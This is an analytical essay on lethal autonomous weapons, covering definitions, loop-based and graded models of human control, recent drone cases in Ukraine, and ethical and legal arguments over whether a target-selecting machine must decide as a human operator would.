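# Must a Weapon That Selects Its Own Targets Decide as a Human Operator Would? Human Oversight Requirements for Lethal Autonomous Weapons

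## Autonomous weapons and the ways humans control them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Selecting a target means choosing which person or object to attack, and engaging it means applying force to it. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Public debate about them is more recent. The United States Department of Defense issued its first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, and states have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

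Most of the debate over autonomous weapons is about what role humans must play. Some people think a person must always make the decision to kill. Others think only the results matter, such as how many civilians die. Still others want human judgment in the decision to use the weapon but not in each shot. A fourth position is that a machine that selects its own targets should stay under real-time human control, so that a person can approve or stop each engagement as it happens, unless the machine decides the way a human operator would.

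### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the American one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (March 2026), a briefing paper for the US Congress, reported that international forums had no agreed definition. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) report that the Geneva expert group has since agreed on one for *lethal* systems. It largely follows the American wording and adds that the engagement results in loss of life.

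Definitions of this kind are very broad. They do not mention artificial intelligence, and a purely mechanical device can meet them. Lundgren and Wood point out that they cover missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar signals, and even landmines. Britain's Ministry of Defence once used a much narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for machines "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no such weapons. Lundgren and Wood object to definitions that settle in advance whether autonomous weapons exist.

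On the broad definition, autonomy describes a machine's relation to a person and is separate from the machine's sophistication. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz 2015) illustrates this with a mine and a toaster, which both work by simple switches and need no human once they are on, but do very different jobs. So we cannot tell from a weapon's autonomy whether it decides as a person would. A landmine, for example, is autonomous on this definition but selects its victim by weight.

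### The steps of an attack and the three loops

An attack has five basic steps. A sensor detects something, a person or program identifies it and what is near it, and a person or program decides whether to attack. The weapon then fires, and afterwards somebody assesses the damage and whether to strike again. Western militaries divide the same sequence into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess).

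In a planned operation, people make many decisions before the first of these steps. The lawyer Ekelhof spoke to more than fifty military practitioners for *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), which describes how NATO's political leadership approves broad sets of targets, analysts study them, legal advisers check them, and a commander puts individual targets on a priority list. Planners then match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians. Ekelhof reports that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 percent of the targeting work. Self-defense is different, because a ship under missile attack has no time for this process.

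The usual terms for human control describe where a person can act once the five steps are under way. With a **human in the loop**, the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected or approved. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War is an early example. A submariner chose an enemy ship and launched the torpedo at it. The torpedo ran straight for 400 meters, then switched on two underwater microphones and corrected the submariner's aim by steering toward the noise of the propeller. The Congressional Research Service also counts modern "fire and forget" missiles as in-the-loop weapons because a person chooses their targets, although nobody can call them back after launch.

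An operator can be in the loop without seeing the target. Scharre and Horowitz explain that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies on computer analysis of radar data, together with altitude, speed and friend-or-foe signals.

With a **human on the loop**, the machine carries out the whole sequence while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American warships have carried since 1980, fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft that have got past a fleet's other defenses. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact file, it searches, detects, evaluates, tracks, engages and assesses the kill by itself. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing supervised defenses of this kind. They concede that an engagement can be so short that the crew cannot prevent the first wrong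 shot, only the next one. They considered this tolerable because the systems were used narrowly, to protect bases and vehicles with people in them, and fired at objects rather than people.

With a **human out of the loop**, nobody can step in before the strike. A person chooses an area and a class of target beforehand. Israel's Harpy searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into one when it finds it. Whoever launches it does not know which radar it will hit. Scharre and Horowitz could find no other operational weapon of this kind in 2015, though the United States had a loitering anti-ship missile in its arsenal in the 1980s. No one can recall a Harpy or a fire-and-forget missile after launch, but the person who fires the missile knows its specific target.

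People often use "autonomous" to mean "out of the loop", as does the Congressional Research Service. The American definition is wider and expressly includes supervised weapons, since a Phalanx that a sailor could switch off still selects its own targets. DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the loop vocabulary suited simple, linear systems but is no longer useful for complex ones. It can still describe the step at which a person can act, though not how well the person acts there.

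### The legal duties that attach to these steps

The law of war imposes duties on whoever plans or carries out an attack. **Distinction** requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objects. **Proportionality** forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. **Precautions** are the feasible steps attackers must take to verify a target and spare civilians, such as choosing a different weapon or time. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when there is doubt.

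Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and critic of autonomous weapons, pointed out in 2012 that the same Protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. This definition gives a programmer no list of features that would identify a civilian.

Removing the operator also changes when a human can perform these duties. The submariner with a Wren could judge one ship, but an officer who launches a Harpy has to judge in advance every radar that might switch on in the search area, along with whatever is beside it.

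### Sharkey's five levels of control

Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, and his classification looks at the quality of a person's involvement as well as its place in the sequence. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, orders the possibilities from most human control to least:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. This is his ideal.
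2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses among them. Sharkey could accept this if the person has the time and attention to weigh each candidate.
3. Software picks the target and a person has to approve it. He rejects this, because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.
4. Software picks the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. He rejects this.
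5. Software picks the target and attacks with no human involvement. He rejects this too.

The first three levels all put a human in the loop, so Sharkey rejects an arrangement that an in-the-loop rule would permit. The second and third levels do not require an autonomous weapon. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) treat target-recommendation software as decision support and distinguish it from weapons that select and engage targets.

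Sharkey objects to the short veto on psychological grounds. People reason in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate, and someone with a few seconds to object can use only the first. People reasoning automatically settle on a single reading of an ambiguous scene, invent intentions to fit it, favor whatever the computer has proposed, and do not look for evidence that might be missing. Sharkey imagines a hurried observer who mistakes muckrakes being loaded onto a truck for rifles, and a man with a gun who seems hostile until someone notices the wolf after his goats.

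The paper's real-world example is the Patriot, an American air defense system that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war in 2003 (Sharkey gives the year as 2004), killing three airmen. Sharkey blames the requirement that operators veto an attack quickly. The deaths alone are not enough to show this, because the system must first have selected friendly aircraft as targets, and it is hard to say how much more time would have helped.

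The objection is also legal. Under the first three levels, an attack requires a person to act, but under the fourth it goes ahead unless a person intervenes. An operator who is still in doubt when the time runs out has therefore let the strike happen, although the law presumes against attack in cases of doubt. A longer window would ease the psychological problem but would not change this default.

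Applying the verdict on level four to every weapon would condemn the Phalanx, which few navies would give up. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a report for Sharkey's organization, keep the first two levels as the default but would let states agree on specific exceptions. Supervision with a veto might be enough for a system that defends a site or vehicle with people in it, such as the Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome. Approval of a single proposed target might be enough where planners have already chosen the objective, or where a human has confirmed that no civilians are present. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making are all reasons for stricter control, and full autonomy is never allowed. This seems the better position, because the danger of a hurried veto depends heavily on what the weapon might hit by mistake, and over open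 sea there is little else to hit.

Sharkey's conditions for adequate control require the commander or operator to be fully aware of the target area at the time of the specific attack, to have time to deliberate, and to have a means of aborting quickly. Read strictly, these conditions exclude some ordinary guided weapons as well as autonomous ones. A fire-and-forget missile cannot be aborted, and a cruise missile may fly for hours while the people who launched it have no current view of the target.

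### Why militaries want to remove the operator

The most pressing reason at present is jamming. A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link, and in Ukraine both sides work hard to break the other's links. Onboard software can finish the flight without one. Amy McAuliffe's September 2026 article *Lethal algorithms* describes a Ukrainian drone that struck a Russian tank in November 2025 after its communications failed. A human had selected the tank and the software handled only the final approach, so a human was in the loop in the same sense as with the Wren torpedo. Some experts expect this division of labor to last. One expert interviewed in *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, doubted that the operator would disappear even in the medium term. A drone that has to fly 200 kilometers on its own may go wrong on the way and endanger friendly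 troops or civilians.

Speed is the older reason for giving weapons autonomy, and the reason the missile defenses have it. Scharre and Horowitz describe reaction times too short for a person to approve each shot and still defend the ship.

Assigning one pilot to each drone takes too many people when armies launch drones by the million. A Russian-language report, RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones get a "Terminator" mode*, describes a planned Ukrainian air defense battery called ALITA, with 64 interceptor drones that fly at up to 450 kilometers an hour. Two people would run it, which the report estimates would cut staff by 70 to 80 percent. An operator will still give the final command, as Ukrainian rules require. This formally keeps a human in the loop, but in a heavy raid, two people approving the work of 64 interceptors would be close to Sharkey's third level, and perhaps to the time pressure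 of the fourth. Swarms leave even more to software. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relays a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* account of three Ukrainian drones whose software coordinated the moment of attack.

### What public evidence shows: Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone flew into Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine, and crashed into a wall on its way to a gas station. It killed three people, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Andrew E. Kramer of *The New York Times* reported in August that an experimental artificial intelligence system had guided the drone in place of a human pilot. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

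The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that operators had directed the drone to a specific gas station, according to Ukrainian officials and the specialists who examined the wreckage. Software selected the target only on the final stretch, and its makers had reportedly trained it to recognize propane tanks. McAuliffe therefore calls this partial autonomy.

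Ukrainian investigators found small Nvidia computers in Russian drones that carried no antennas for remote control. They also read unencrypted data on the hardware, including images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of objects to attack. These findings come from one side in the war, but Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars.

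The drone's wreckage had no antenna, which is good evidence that no human could have intervened at the end. People sent the drone to a gas station in a city, but the wreckage is much weaker evidence of what they had chosen for it to attack. If they had picked that gas station as the target, then software that steers toward a tank inside it resembles the seeker on a homing missile, and the weapon arguably had a human in the loop. If they had given it only a place to start looking, it was closer to a Harpy.

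Other cases rely even more on inference. A Ukrainian manufacturer, Oleksandr Kokhanovsky, said in 2026 that ten quadcopters had flown to the front near Bakhmut two years earlier, switched to a fully autonomous mode and killed several Russian soldiers. According to TSN's Russian-language account, *How Ukrainian AI drones decided for the first time to kill*, Kokhanovsky was not there, no video exists, and the unit inferred the result from a piloted drone it sent over the area afterwards. Ukraine's defense ministry did not answer questions about the test. The evidence that Russia's V2U drone can operate autonomously is stronger, because Ukrainian analysts found that versions from late 2025 had no external communications hardware. McAuliffe notes that nobody has reliable numbers for either side, and that such weapons are probably a small share of the millions of drones used so far.

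## The case for requiring a machine to decide as a human would

Armies already let soldiers choose targets without supervision, as when a rifleman on patrol decides whether a figure in a doorway is a threat. Few people think this is wrong in itself, yet many object when a machine has the same freedom. One explanation is that the rifleman decides in a way we understand and, at least sometimes, trust. The human-likeness standard builds on this explanation and holds that a machine must not select and engage targets without real-time human control unless it decides as a human operator would.

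### What the standard forbids

How the standard treats any weapon that selects its own targets depends only on whether the weapon decides as a human operator would and whether a person can approve or stop each engagement as it happens.

| | A person can approve or stop each engagement | Nobody can step in before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine decides as a human operator would** | Permits | Permits |
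| **The machine decides in some other way** | Permits | Forbids |

The Phalanx selects targets from radar returns, not as a sailor would, but it meets the standard because a sailor can switch it off. The Harpy does not decide as a human would, and no operator can switch it off, so the standard forbids it. Anyone who thinks this too strict for a weapon that attacks radars could limit the standard to attacks on people. As for an unsupervised machine that decides like a human, the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) describes a hypothetical weapon with something like moral agency, calls it "a loop of its own", and reports that none exists.

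The standard can forbid the more accurate of two machines. Suppose human operators wrongly fire in ten of a thousand encounters with civilians. An unsupervised machine fires in only two, but any operator would have seen at once that those two civilians were harmless. The standard forbids this machine and permits another that makes the same ten mistakes as the operators. This looks perverse to people who judge weapons only by their results. A defender could reply that how a machine decides matters in itself, enough to justify some extra deaths, or that how it decides is evidence of how it will behave in the next thousand encounters, which may be nothing like the first.

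The word "unless" is ambiguous too. In strict logic, the standard requires only that an unsupervised machine decide as a human would. It does not permit every such machine to go unsupervised, just as a rule that nobody may drive unless they have a license does not permit license holders to drive drunk. In ordinary speech, though, "unless" suggests that a machine that decides as a human would no longer needs a supervisor. An argument for the strict reading may give no support to that permission.

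The standard also needs to specify which human operator it means, since some soldiers are frightened, exhausted or vengeful. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges criticisms that rest on the weapons not being human. Heller argues that anyone who cites human compassion as a reason to oppose these weapons must also consider the soldiers who fail to show it and deliberately kill a civilian. The sensible version of the standard refers to a competent operator who has time to think and intends to obey the law, which makes it a standard for how a human should decide rather than a description of how one would.

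### Four meanings of "in the same way"

Sharkey's example of the goatherd helps to separate the possible meanings of "in the same way". A drone watches a hillside where fighters have been active. A man raises a rifle and fires. There are goats nearby, and a wolf is hunting them outside the frame. Sharkey imagined a hurried observer who takes the man for a fighter. We can instead assume a better operator, who pans the camera, sees the wolf and holds fire.

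The least demanding requirement is that the machine make the same decisions as a human operator. It must spare the goatherd, but it can do so for any reason. It might follow a rule against firing near livestock, which would give the wrong answer when a fighter shoots at a patrol from among the goats. Agreement in one case therefore proves very little, and the requirement is meaningful only if it covers a wide range of cases.

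We might instead require the machine to decide for the same reasons as the operator. The operator holds fire because the man is taking no part in the fighting, and the wolf is the evidence for that. We could change the scene to test whether the machine responds to the same fact. If the goats wander off and the wolf remains, it should still hold fire. If the goats remain and the man turns his rifle on a patrol, it should no longer hold fire. The livestock rule fails both tests. In a stronger sense of "reasons", however, the machine's verdict must vary with the right facts and the machine must also regard those facts as reasons, as a person does who believes that the man's innocence matters.

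Requiring the same process means that the machine must go through steps like the operator's: notice the shot, suspect a fighter, wonder what he is aiming at, look around, and change its mind. This seems hard to justify as a requirement in its own right. A machine with wide-angle sensors might detect the man, the goats and the wolf together and never suspect him, which would be an improvement. The hurried observer's process is also human, but it gets the goatherd killed. At most, a shared process is some evidence that the machine will agree with people in untested cases.

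Last, the machine might need a human operator's capacity to doubt, hold fire or refuse. On the hillside, it would recognize that its information was incomplete, and wait or ask someone. It need not make the same decisions as an operator, since it might wait longer than any person would. The goatherd's case does not test the capacity to refuse, because the law already requires an attacker to spare him. Suppose instead that he is an enemy soldier who has slipped away from his post to save his family's animals. He is a lawful target, but an operator who knew all this could still decide not to shoot him.

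Several writers argue separately for parts of this standard, and they do not all mean the same thing by it. The closest to a full statement is *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a talk that the law professor Lieblich (2016) gave to the Geneva experts. Lieblich concluded that machines may not make final targeting decisions "as long as they do not possess the ability to exercise true discretion". This covers the standard's restriction on machines, but Lieblich did not add that a machine with true discretion could go unsupervised.

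### Judgment and the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make two objections to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules. Many philosophers who disagree about nearly everything else accept this. Even John Stuart Mill, who thought a single principle lay behind all of morality, believed nobody could write rules of conduct that needed no exceptions. Knowing when a rule applies, and when another matters more, takes sensitivity and imagination. A computer that only follows rules would lack these, so it would sometimes go wrong where a decent person would not.

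The law of war has the same difficulty, according to Schieman (2024) in *LAWS and the Law*. Schieman, who teaches at the US military academy at West Point, cites a treaty article that requires "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians in operations at sea or in the air. The rule depends on the word "reasonable", which even fluent speakers find very hard to define. Other rules make sense only in light of further rules. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing an enemy "treacherously", which a newcomer would probably not recognize as a ban on assassination. Rules can also conflict in practice. The red cross protects medical vehicles, but in some counterinsurgencies soldiers had permission to attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be giving life-saving care, because the enemy used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence.

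The philosopher MacIntosh (2017), however, argues that much of what matters most in moral life is disciplining ourselves to follow rules, which programmers could build into a machine. On this view, robots lack no crucial feature of human morality.

Machine learning has weakened the objection from rules in a different way. Purves and colleagues had in mind narrow weapons that could not hold a conversation. A system that learns from examples does not need anyone to write the rule down, much as children learn when they may hit back without hearing a full theory of self-defense. Schieman replies that nobody can be sure what such a system has learned. If engineers trained one on lawful attacks, it would learn something close to the rule that targeting civilians is always illegal, but with exceptions its makers could not see. Schieman also claimed that trained systems cope badly with situations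 unlike their training data. That was reasonable when ChatGPT was new, but general-purpose models have since become far better at applying written rules to unfamiliar cases. The worry about hidden exceptions has held up better because it applies even to capable systems.

Under the objection from rules, then, a machine must reach the same verdicts as a human would in cases that nobody thought to list. A machine that acquired good judgment would meet this requirement, so the objection supports the "unless" clause. The judgment does not strictly have to be human, although people are the only example we have of it.

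The other objection from Purves and colleagues is that machines cannot act for moral reasons, which would remain true even if their decisions were perfect. To act for a reason, one must have some attitude toward it, such as believing that it counts in favor of what one does, and machines have no attitudes. Purves and colleagues illustrate the objection with two soldiers. The first is a racist who joins a just war for the chance to kill people he hates, but who kills only lawful targets. In their view, something is wrong with these killings even though each target is legitimate. The second is a sociopath who fights within the rules but to whom moral reasons mean nothing. They concede that some sociopaths get into every army, but argue that a state that chose to send large numbers of them to war would be doing something worse than failing to screen them out. They think deploying autonomous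 weapons is much like sending those sociopaths.

This is the stronger version of the demand for the same reasons. A machine might spare every goatherd, and change its decision whenever the relevant facts changed, and still fail because it would not believe that the man's innocence mattered. Only something with a mind could meet this condition, so the "unless" clause would apply to almost nothing. Purves and colleagues say that only a small minority confidently expect engineers to replicate the human mind.

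They do not conclude that states should never use autonomous weapons. They think the lack of right reasons always counts against a weapon, but that other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the machines made far fewer moral or practical mistakes than soldiers. They accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary mine escapes, since only the first chooses whom to kill. They would still count it as a moral improvement in one respect, because it would spare civilians. Unlike the standard, their position still objects to an unsupervised machine that merely behaves like a human, and might accept one that decides in an alien way if it saved enough people.

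Whether the argument from reasons succeeds depends on an older dispute about killing. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, a survey of the main ethical objections, Leveringhaus (2022) distinguishes a tradition that judges a killing by the killer's intentions from one that judges it by whether the target has become liable to attack, for example by posing an unjust threat. On the second view, the racist soldier is a bad man, but it was permissible to kill the people he killed, and a machine's lack of reasons is no objection to what it does.

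Supervised weapons, which the standard permits, pose a problem even for those who care about the killer's reasons. If a machine selects a target and a sailor simply does not press the stop button, it is not obvious whose reasons lie behind the killing. The sailor may have no reason beyond trust in the machine. The argument from reasons therefore seems to imply that a person must choose each target, which is more than the standard requires.

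### Discretion

Lieblich's talk drew on *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (Lieblich and Benvenisti, 2016), a chapter written with Eyal Benvenisti, another international lawyer. The chapter approaches the problem through administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers.

They first treat modern war as a kind of government. Most wars now set a powerful army against an armed group in a weak state, and the army has power over the lives of local civilians much as a government would. If so, the army owes civilians on the other side some of what a government owes its own people. Lieblich points out that Europe's 1995 data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects that rest solely on automated processing. He suggests that a state that protects its own citizens in this way can hardly subject foreigners to automated decisions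 about whether they live.

The argument then draws on a familiar rule that officials with a power to decide must consider each case and not bind themselves in advance by a fixed policy. Considering a person's own case is a way of respecting them, and nobody can foresee complicated situations well enough to settle them beforehand. Lieblich reads the duty in Protocol I to take "constant care" to spare civilians as requiring the same of attackers until the moment they fire.

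On this argument, an unsupervised weapon breaks the rule because its software fixes its decisions before it encounters anyone. If its settings treat every man who fires a rifle in the search area as a target, the decision about the goatherd is made before he climbs the hill. Lieblich calls such attacks arbitrary in themselves, even when the results happen to be good. The machine lacks metacognition, the ability to examine its own thinking and notice that it might be wrong.

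Lieblich anticipates several objections. One is that the programmers exercised discretion when they wrote the software. But they did so long before the attack, and the duty applies during it. Another is that the commander exercised discretion by choosing to launch. Lieblich replies that a weapon whose actions the commander can foresee exactly is too simple to meet the law's complex standards, while the commander probably cannot foresee what a weapon sophisticated enough to meet them will do. A third suggestion is to program the weapon to freeze whenever a situation becomes too complex. Lieblich replies that recognizing complexity already takes discretion.

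The dilemma is weakest in simple situations. Someone who launches a weapon against warships in an empty stretch of ocean may be able to foresee its behavior well enough. Lieblich answers that even enemy soldiers are not always targets. They may be wounded or surrendering, so "some kernel of discretion" must remain. That is true, but this requires much less discretion than judging a man on a hillside.

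A harder objection is that human soldiers' discretion is also bound. A military order is meant to relieve the person who receives it of weighing the reasons for and against. Soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders but are otherwise supposed to obey. If bound discretion makes an attack arbitrary, then much ordinary soldiering is arbitrary too. Lieblich and Benvenisti could reply that somebody in the chain of command exercised discretion, but their opponents can say the same of the officer who launches the machine. The better response is that an order usually concerns a particular target. Someone has considered that house or convoy, and a soldier who finds children there can stop, whereas nobody has considered the particular radar that a Harpy will find or the man whom an antipersonnel version might find.

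This argument fits the standard best. It relies on the capacity to doubt and reconsider, and treats machines' lack of that capacity as something that might change. Real-time control also solves the problem, because a person who can adjust the weapon up to the last minute supplies the missing discretion. Lieblich adds that such a weapon may not be autonomous at all.

It is unclear what would count as "true" discretion. A system can already estimate its own uncertainty and hand doubtful cases to a person, which is a modest form of checking its own thinking. A good enough version of this should satisfy the rule against fixed policies if the rule exists only to produce good decisions. But if the rule also exists to show respect for the individual, the machine may have to be capable of respect. The argument from discretion would then require the machine to have a mind, as the argument from reasons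 does, and the "unless" clause would again cover fewer machines.

### The freedom not to fire

Leveringhaus objects that when no person is involved at the point where a weapon fires, nobody can revise the decision to kill. Soldiers have often failed to shoot at the enemy, even under orders, but an unsupervised weapon will attack once it has selected a target. Its programmer has already decided that enemy soldiers will die, and the machine makes only the "micro-choice" of which ones.

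One can object on behalf of people even when it is lawful to kill them. Leveringhaus accepts that enemy soldiers have no moral claim against being attacked, but killing someone can be permissible without being desirable. Pity and mercy are sometimes good reasons to hold fire, though nobody is obliged to act on them.

*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) points out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, and that armies have always used this permission selectively. A force of machines that attacked every lawful target it could find would obey each rule and still make war much more destructive. The paper's best-known example of such restraint is George Orwell's, from the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because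 the trousers made the man look like a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist".

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the US Navy lawyer Coffin (2019) objects to Leveringhaus that engineers can build restraint into the weapon. A commander could give it strict rules of engagement in a limited conflict and allow it everything the law permits in an unlimited one. This answers the fear that machines will always use the maximum lawful force. It would do less to protect Orwell's soldier, since nobody would have thought to write a rule about sparing a man who is holding up his trousers.

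Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a machine that mimicked human restraint would weaken their case, although they see few signs that states plan to build one. Such a machine would meet their point about the law, because it would also leave some lawful targets alone. It might not meet their other point, that the outcome should stay open until the end, because they suggest that a programmed act of mercy would still follow a script. They also warn that a machine that copied human behavior might copy fear, revenge and hatred along with the restraint.

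Their emphasis on openness goes too far. They say what matters is the possibility of a different outcome, even one that comes from "sheer whim". If that were right, engineers could satisfy them with a random number generator that spared one lawful target in twenty, but nobody would think this restored humanity to the battlefield. In Orwell's case, we value that he saw something about the man and responded to it. The argument therefore returns to mercy, where Heller's point about cruelty applies, and to the need for a machine to act for reasons.

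How much these writers support the standard depends on what counts as refusing. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order. Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, notes that this implies a weapon able to refuse would be less of a problem. Software that declines to fire when there are too many civilians near the target seems quite feasible, and Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, ask whether future robots should also refuse orders that appear immoral. But Leveringhaus means an agent that can go against its instructions, and a weapon that declines to fire because it was programmed to is still following its instructions. On his view, the "unless" clause covers no machine of this kind, however cautious its settings.

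Holland Michel also sees a drawback to refusal. A person does not obey the law just because a machine stops them from breaking it. The law places the duty to comply on the human, and the more of that job the weapon takes over, the less of it the human does.

Leveringhaus thinks autonomous weapons could be justified despite the loss of human agency if they saved enough lives, because using a machine to kill an enemy soldier does not wrong him. The burden of proof is on those who want the weapons. He also admits that distance had eroded the freedom to hold fire before autonomous weapons arrived. A bomber pilot at 15,000 feet who never sees a target has little occasion for mercy, but still has to decide whether to release the bomb. Someone supervising an automatic weapon may have almost no chance to override it. Leveringhaus thinks such weapons are more troubling than people commonly assume,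 whereas the standard permits them.

Coffin's position is almost the opposite of the human-likeness standard. He argues that giving a machine the power to make ethical decisions crosses a moral line. He would let machines select targets only where no ethical decision arises, and thinks the clearest case is naval combat between comparable powers. He could therefore accept a crude machine that attacked only warships, but not an unsupervised one that weighed right and wrong as a person does.

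### Errors a commander would recognize

The remaining, practical argument is that human mistakes are easier to prevent and investigate. Commanders know that tired sentries fire at noises and that nervous troops at a checkpoint shoot at a car that does not slow down, so armies have learned to post warning signs, set distances and rotate the guard. After a mistake, an investigator can ask the soldier what he saw. If a drone killed the goatherd because it failed to look for what he was shooting at, any officer would understand the error and know what instruction would prevent the next one. If it killed him because of a pattern in the shadows his goats cast, nobody would have thought to guard against it, and finding the cause might take months.

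Leveringhaus regards unpredictability as the most serious objection to the weapons that armies are likely to build. He imagines a robot on occupation duty that learns to treat children in general as threats because one child once threw a rock at it. He asks how anyone can be sure that an autonomous submarine will not mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. He thinks using such weapons outside remote areas is almost always reckless.

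Leveringhaus's opponents say that people are unpredictable too. He gives three answers: people would still do most of the fighting that involves enemy soldiers, so their mistakes would remain; machines were unlikely to do any better at the time of writing; and a fully armed weapon system can do far more damage than one soldier. The second concerns the technology of 2022 and could stop being true. The third matters more as armies buy weapons in bulk. A soldier's misjudgment is usually his own, but thousands of drones running the same software share the same mistake, even if it is one a human would make.

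The practical argument is that a machine should reach the same verdicts as a human operator and, in particular, make the same kinds of mistakes. This argument doesn't depend on claims about minds or mercy, so the "unless" clause can apply to more than it does under the arguments from reasons or agency. A machine that erred as soldiers do would fit the precautions armies already take, and a commander could supervise it about as closely as a patrol.

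The practical argument is really a case for predictability, however, and making a machine decide as a human would is only one way to achieve that. A landmine is nothing like a person, yet everyone knows what sets it off. Thorough testing might also make a machine predictable even if it decides very differently from a person. If trials showed that a drone often confused camera tripods with rifles, its commander could keep it away from journalists. So the practical argument would allow some unsupervised machines that the standard forbids. It applies best to weapons too complicated for anyone to map their errors in advance, which are also the only weapons that could plausibly handle the hillside.

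The argument from predictability also conflicts with the argument from mercy. A commander who wants to know what a weapon will do has no use for one that may spare an enemy soldier out of pity. Defenders of the standard can ask for a machine that makes familiar mistakes and stops when in doubt, or for one that is free to refuse, but the freer it is to refuse, the less predictable it becomes. Armies manage the same tension in human soldiers through discipline and courts-martial, which would have little effect on a drone.

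## The view that a person must always decide, however human-like the machine

The human-likeness standard allows that engineers might one day build a weapon fit to choose its targets alone. Many campaigners and some philosophers reject this. They think a person must decide on each killing however well the machine decides, so they would remove the standard's exception for human-like machines. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, wrote in 2012 that people should review any automated process before it uses lethal force, "even if measurably better than human performance". Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, quotes the passage as an example of an objection that no progress in engineering could meet. Read literally, Asaro's rule is also stricter than the standard about supervised weapons, because it requires review before the weapon fires, and a supervisor with a stop button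 may not have reviewed anything.

### The argument from dignity

Heyns, a lawyer, defends this view in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*. He was the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings when he put the issue before the Human Rights Council in 2013. To judge whether these weapons can choose targets properly, he imagines a kind of Turing test, in which experts look at the results of attacks and try to tell which ones people directed and which ones machines did. A machine would pass if its results consistently matched or beat those of people. The test covers only agreement in decisions, the least demanding kind of human-likeness, and some people think passing it is enough. Heyns argues that a machine that passes still should not hold the power of life and death, even if machines clearly outperformed people and could save many lives.

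The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, and a report that the campaign group Human Rights Watch published the same year contain much the same reasoning. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Every human being has a worth that others must respect, and enemy soldiers keep it even when the law allows an attack on them.
2. To kill someone without denying that worth, the killer must grasp what a life is worth and judge that this person's death is necessary.
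3. An unsupervised weapon does neither. It compares sensor readings with a stored description and fires when they match.
4. The commander who launched it has not judged this person's case either.
5. The target therefore dies without anyone having considered him, which treats him as an object.

The fourth step is easy to underrate. Like the officer who launches a Harpy, the commander has chosen a kind of target and an area to search, but not the particular person attacked. Heyns says that people targeted this way become "zeros and ones" in the weapon's sights. Earlier campaigns against weapons mostly concerned their effects, such as the injuries from mines or poison gas, but this one concerns how the decision to kill is made, so better results do not answer it.

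Suppose a machine passes Heyns's test. It spares the goatherd and an hour later kills a fighter whom any competent operator would also have attacked. On the dignity view, the fighter is still wronged, even though he has no complaint about the choice of target, because nobody weighed his life before ending it. The machine copied only the results of such weighing. Similarly, a widow would have reason to mind whether a condolence letter came from a friend or from a company's automated system, even if the wording were identical.

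It is less clear why the one who weighs has to be human. If the wrong lies in a machine's failure to understand what a life is worth, then a machine that truly understood this would remove the wrong, and the "unless" clause would still apply to machines with minds. Human Rights Watch mostly reasons this way, arguing that robots cannot value a life because they have none to lose. Heyns goes further in a 2016 passage that Lim quotes, saying that each use of force against a person requires "another human being" to "decide afresh". Only this stronger view applies however human-like the machine becomes. It is also harder to defend, because its supporters have to explain what being human adds once a machine has every relevant capacity.

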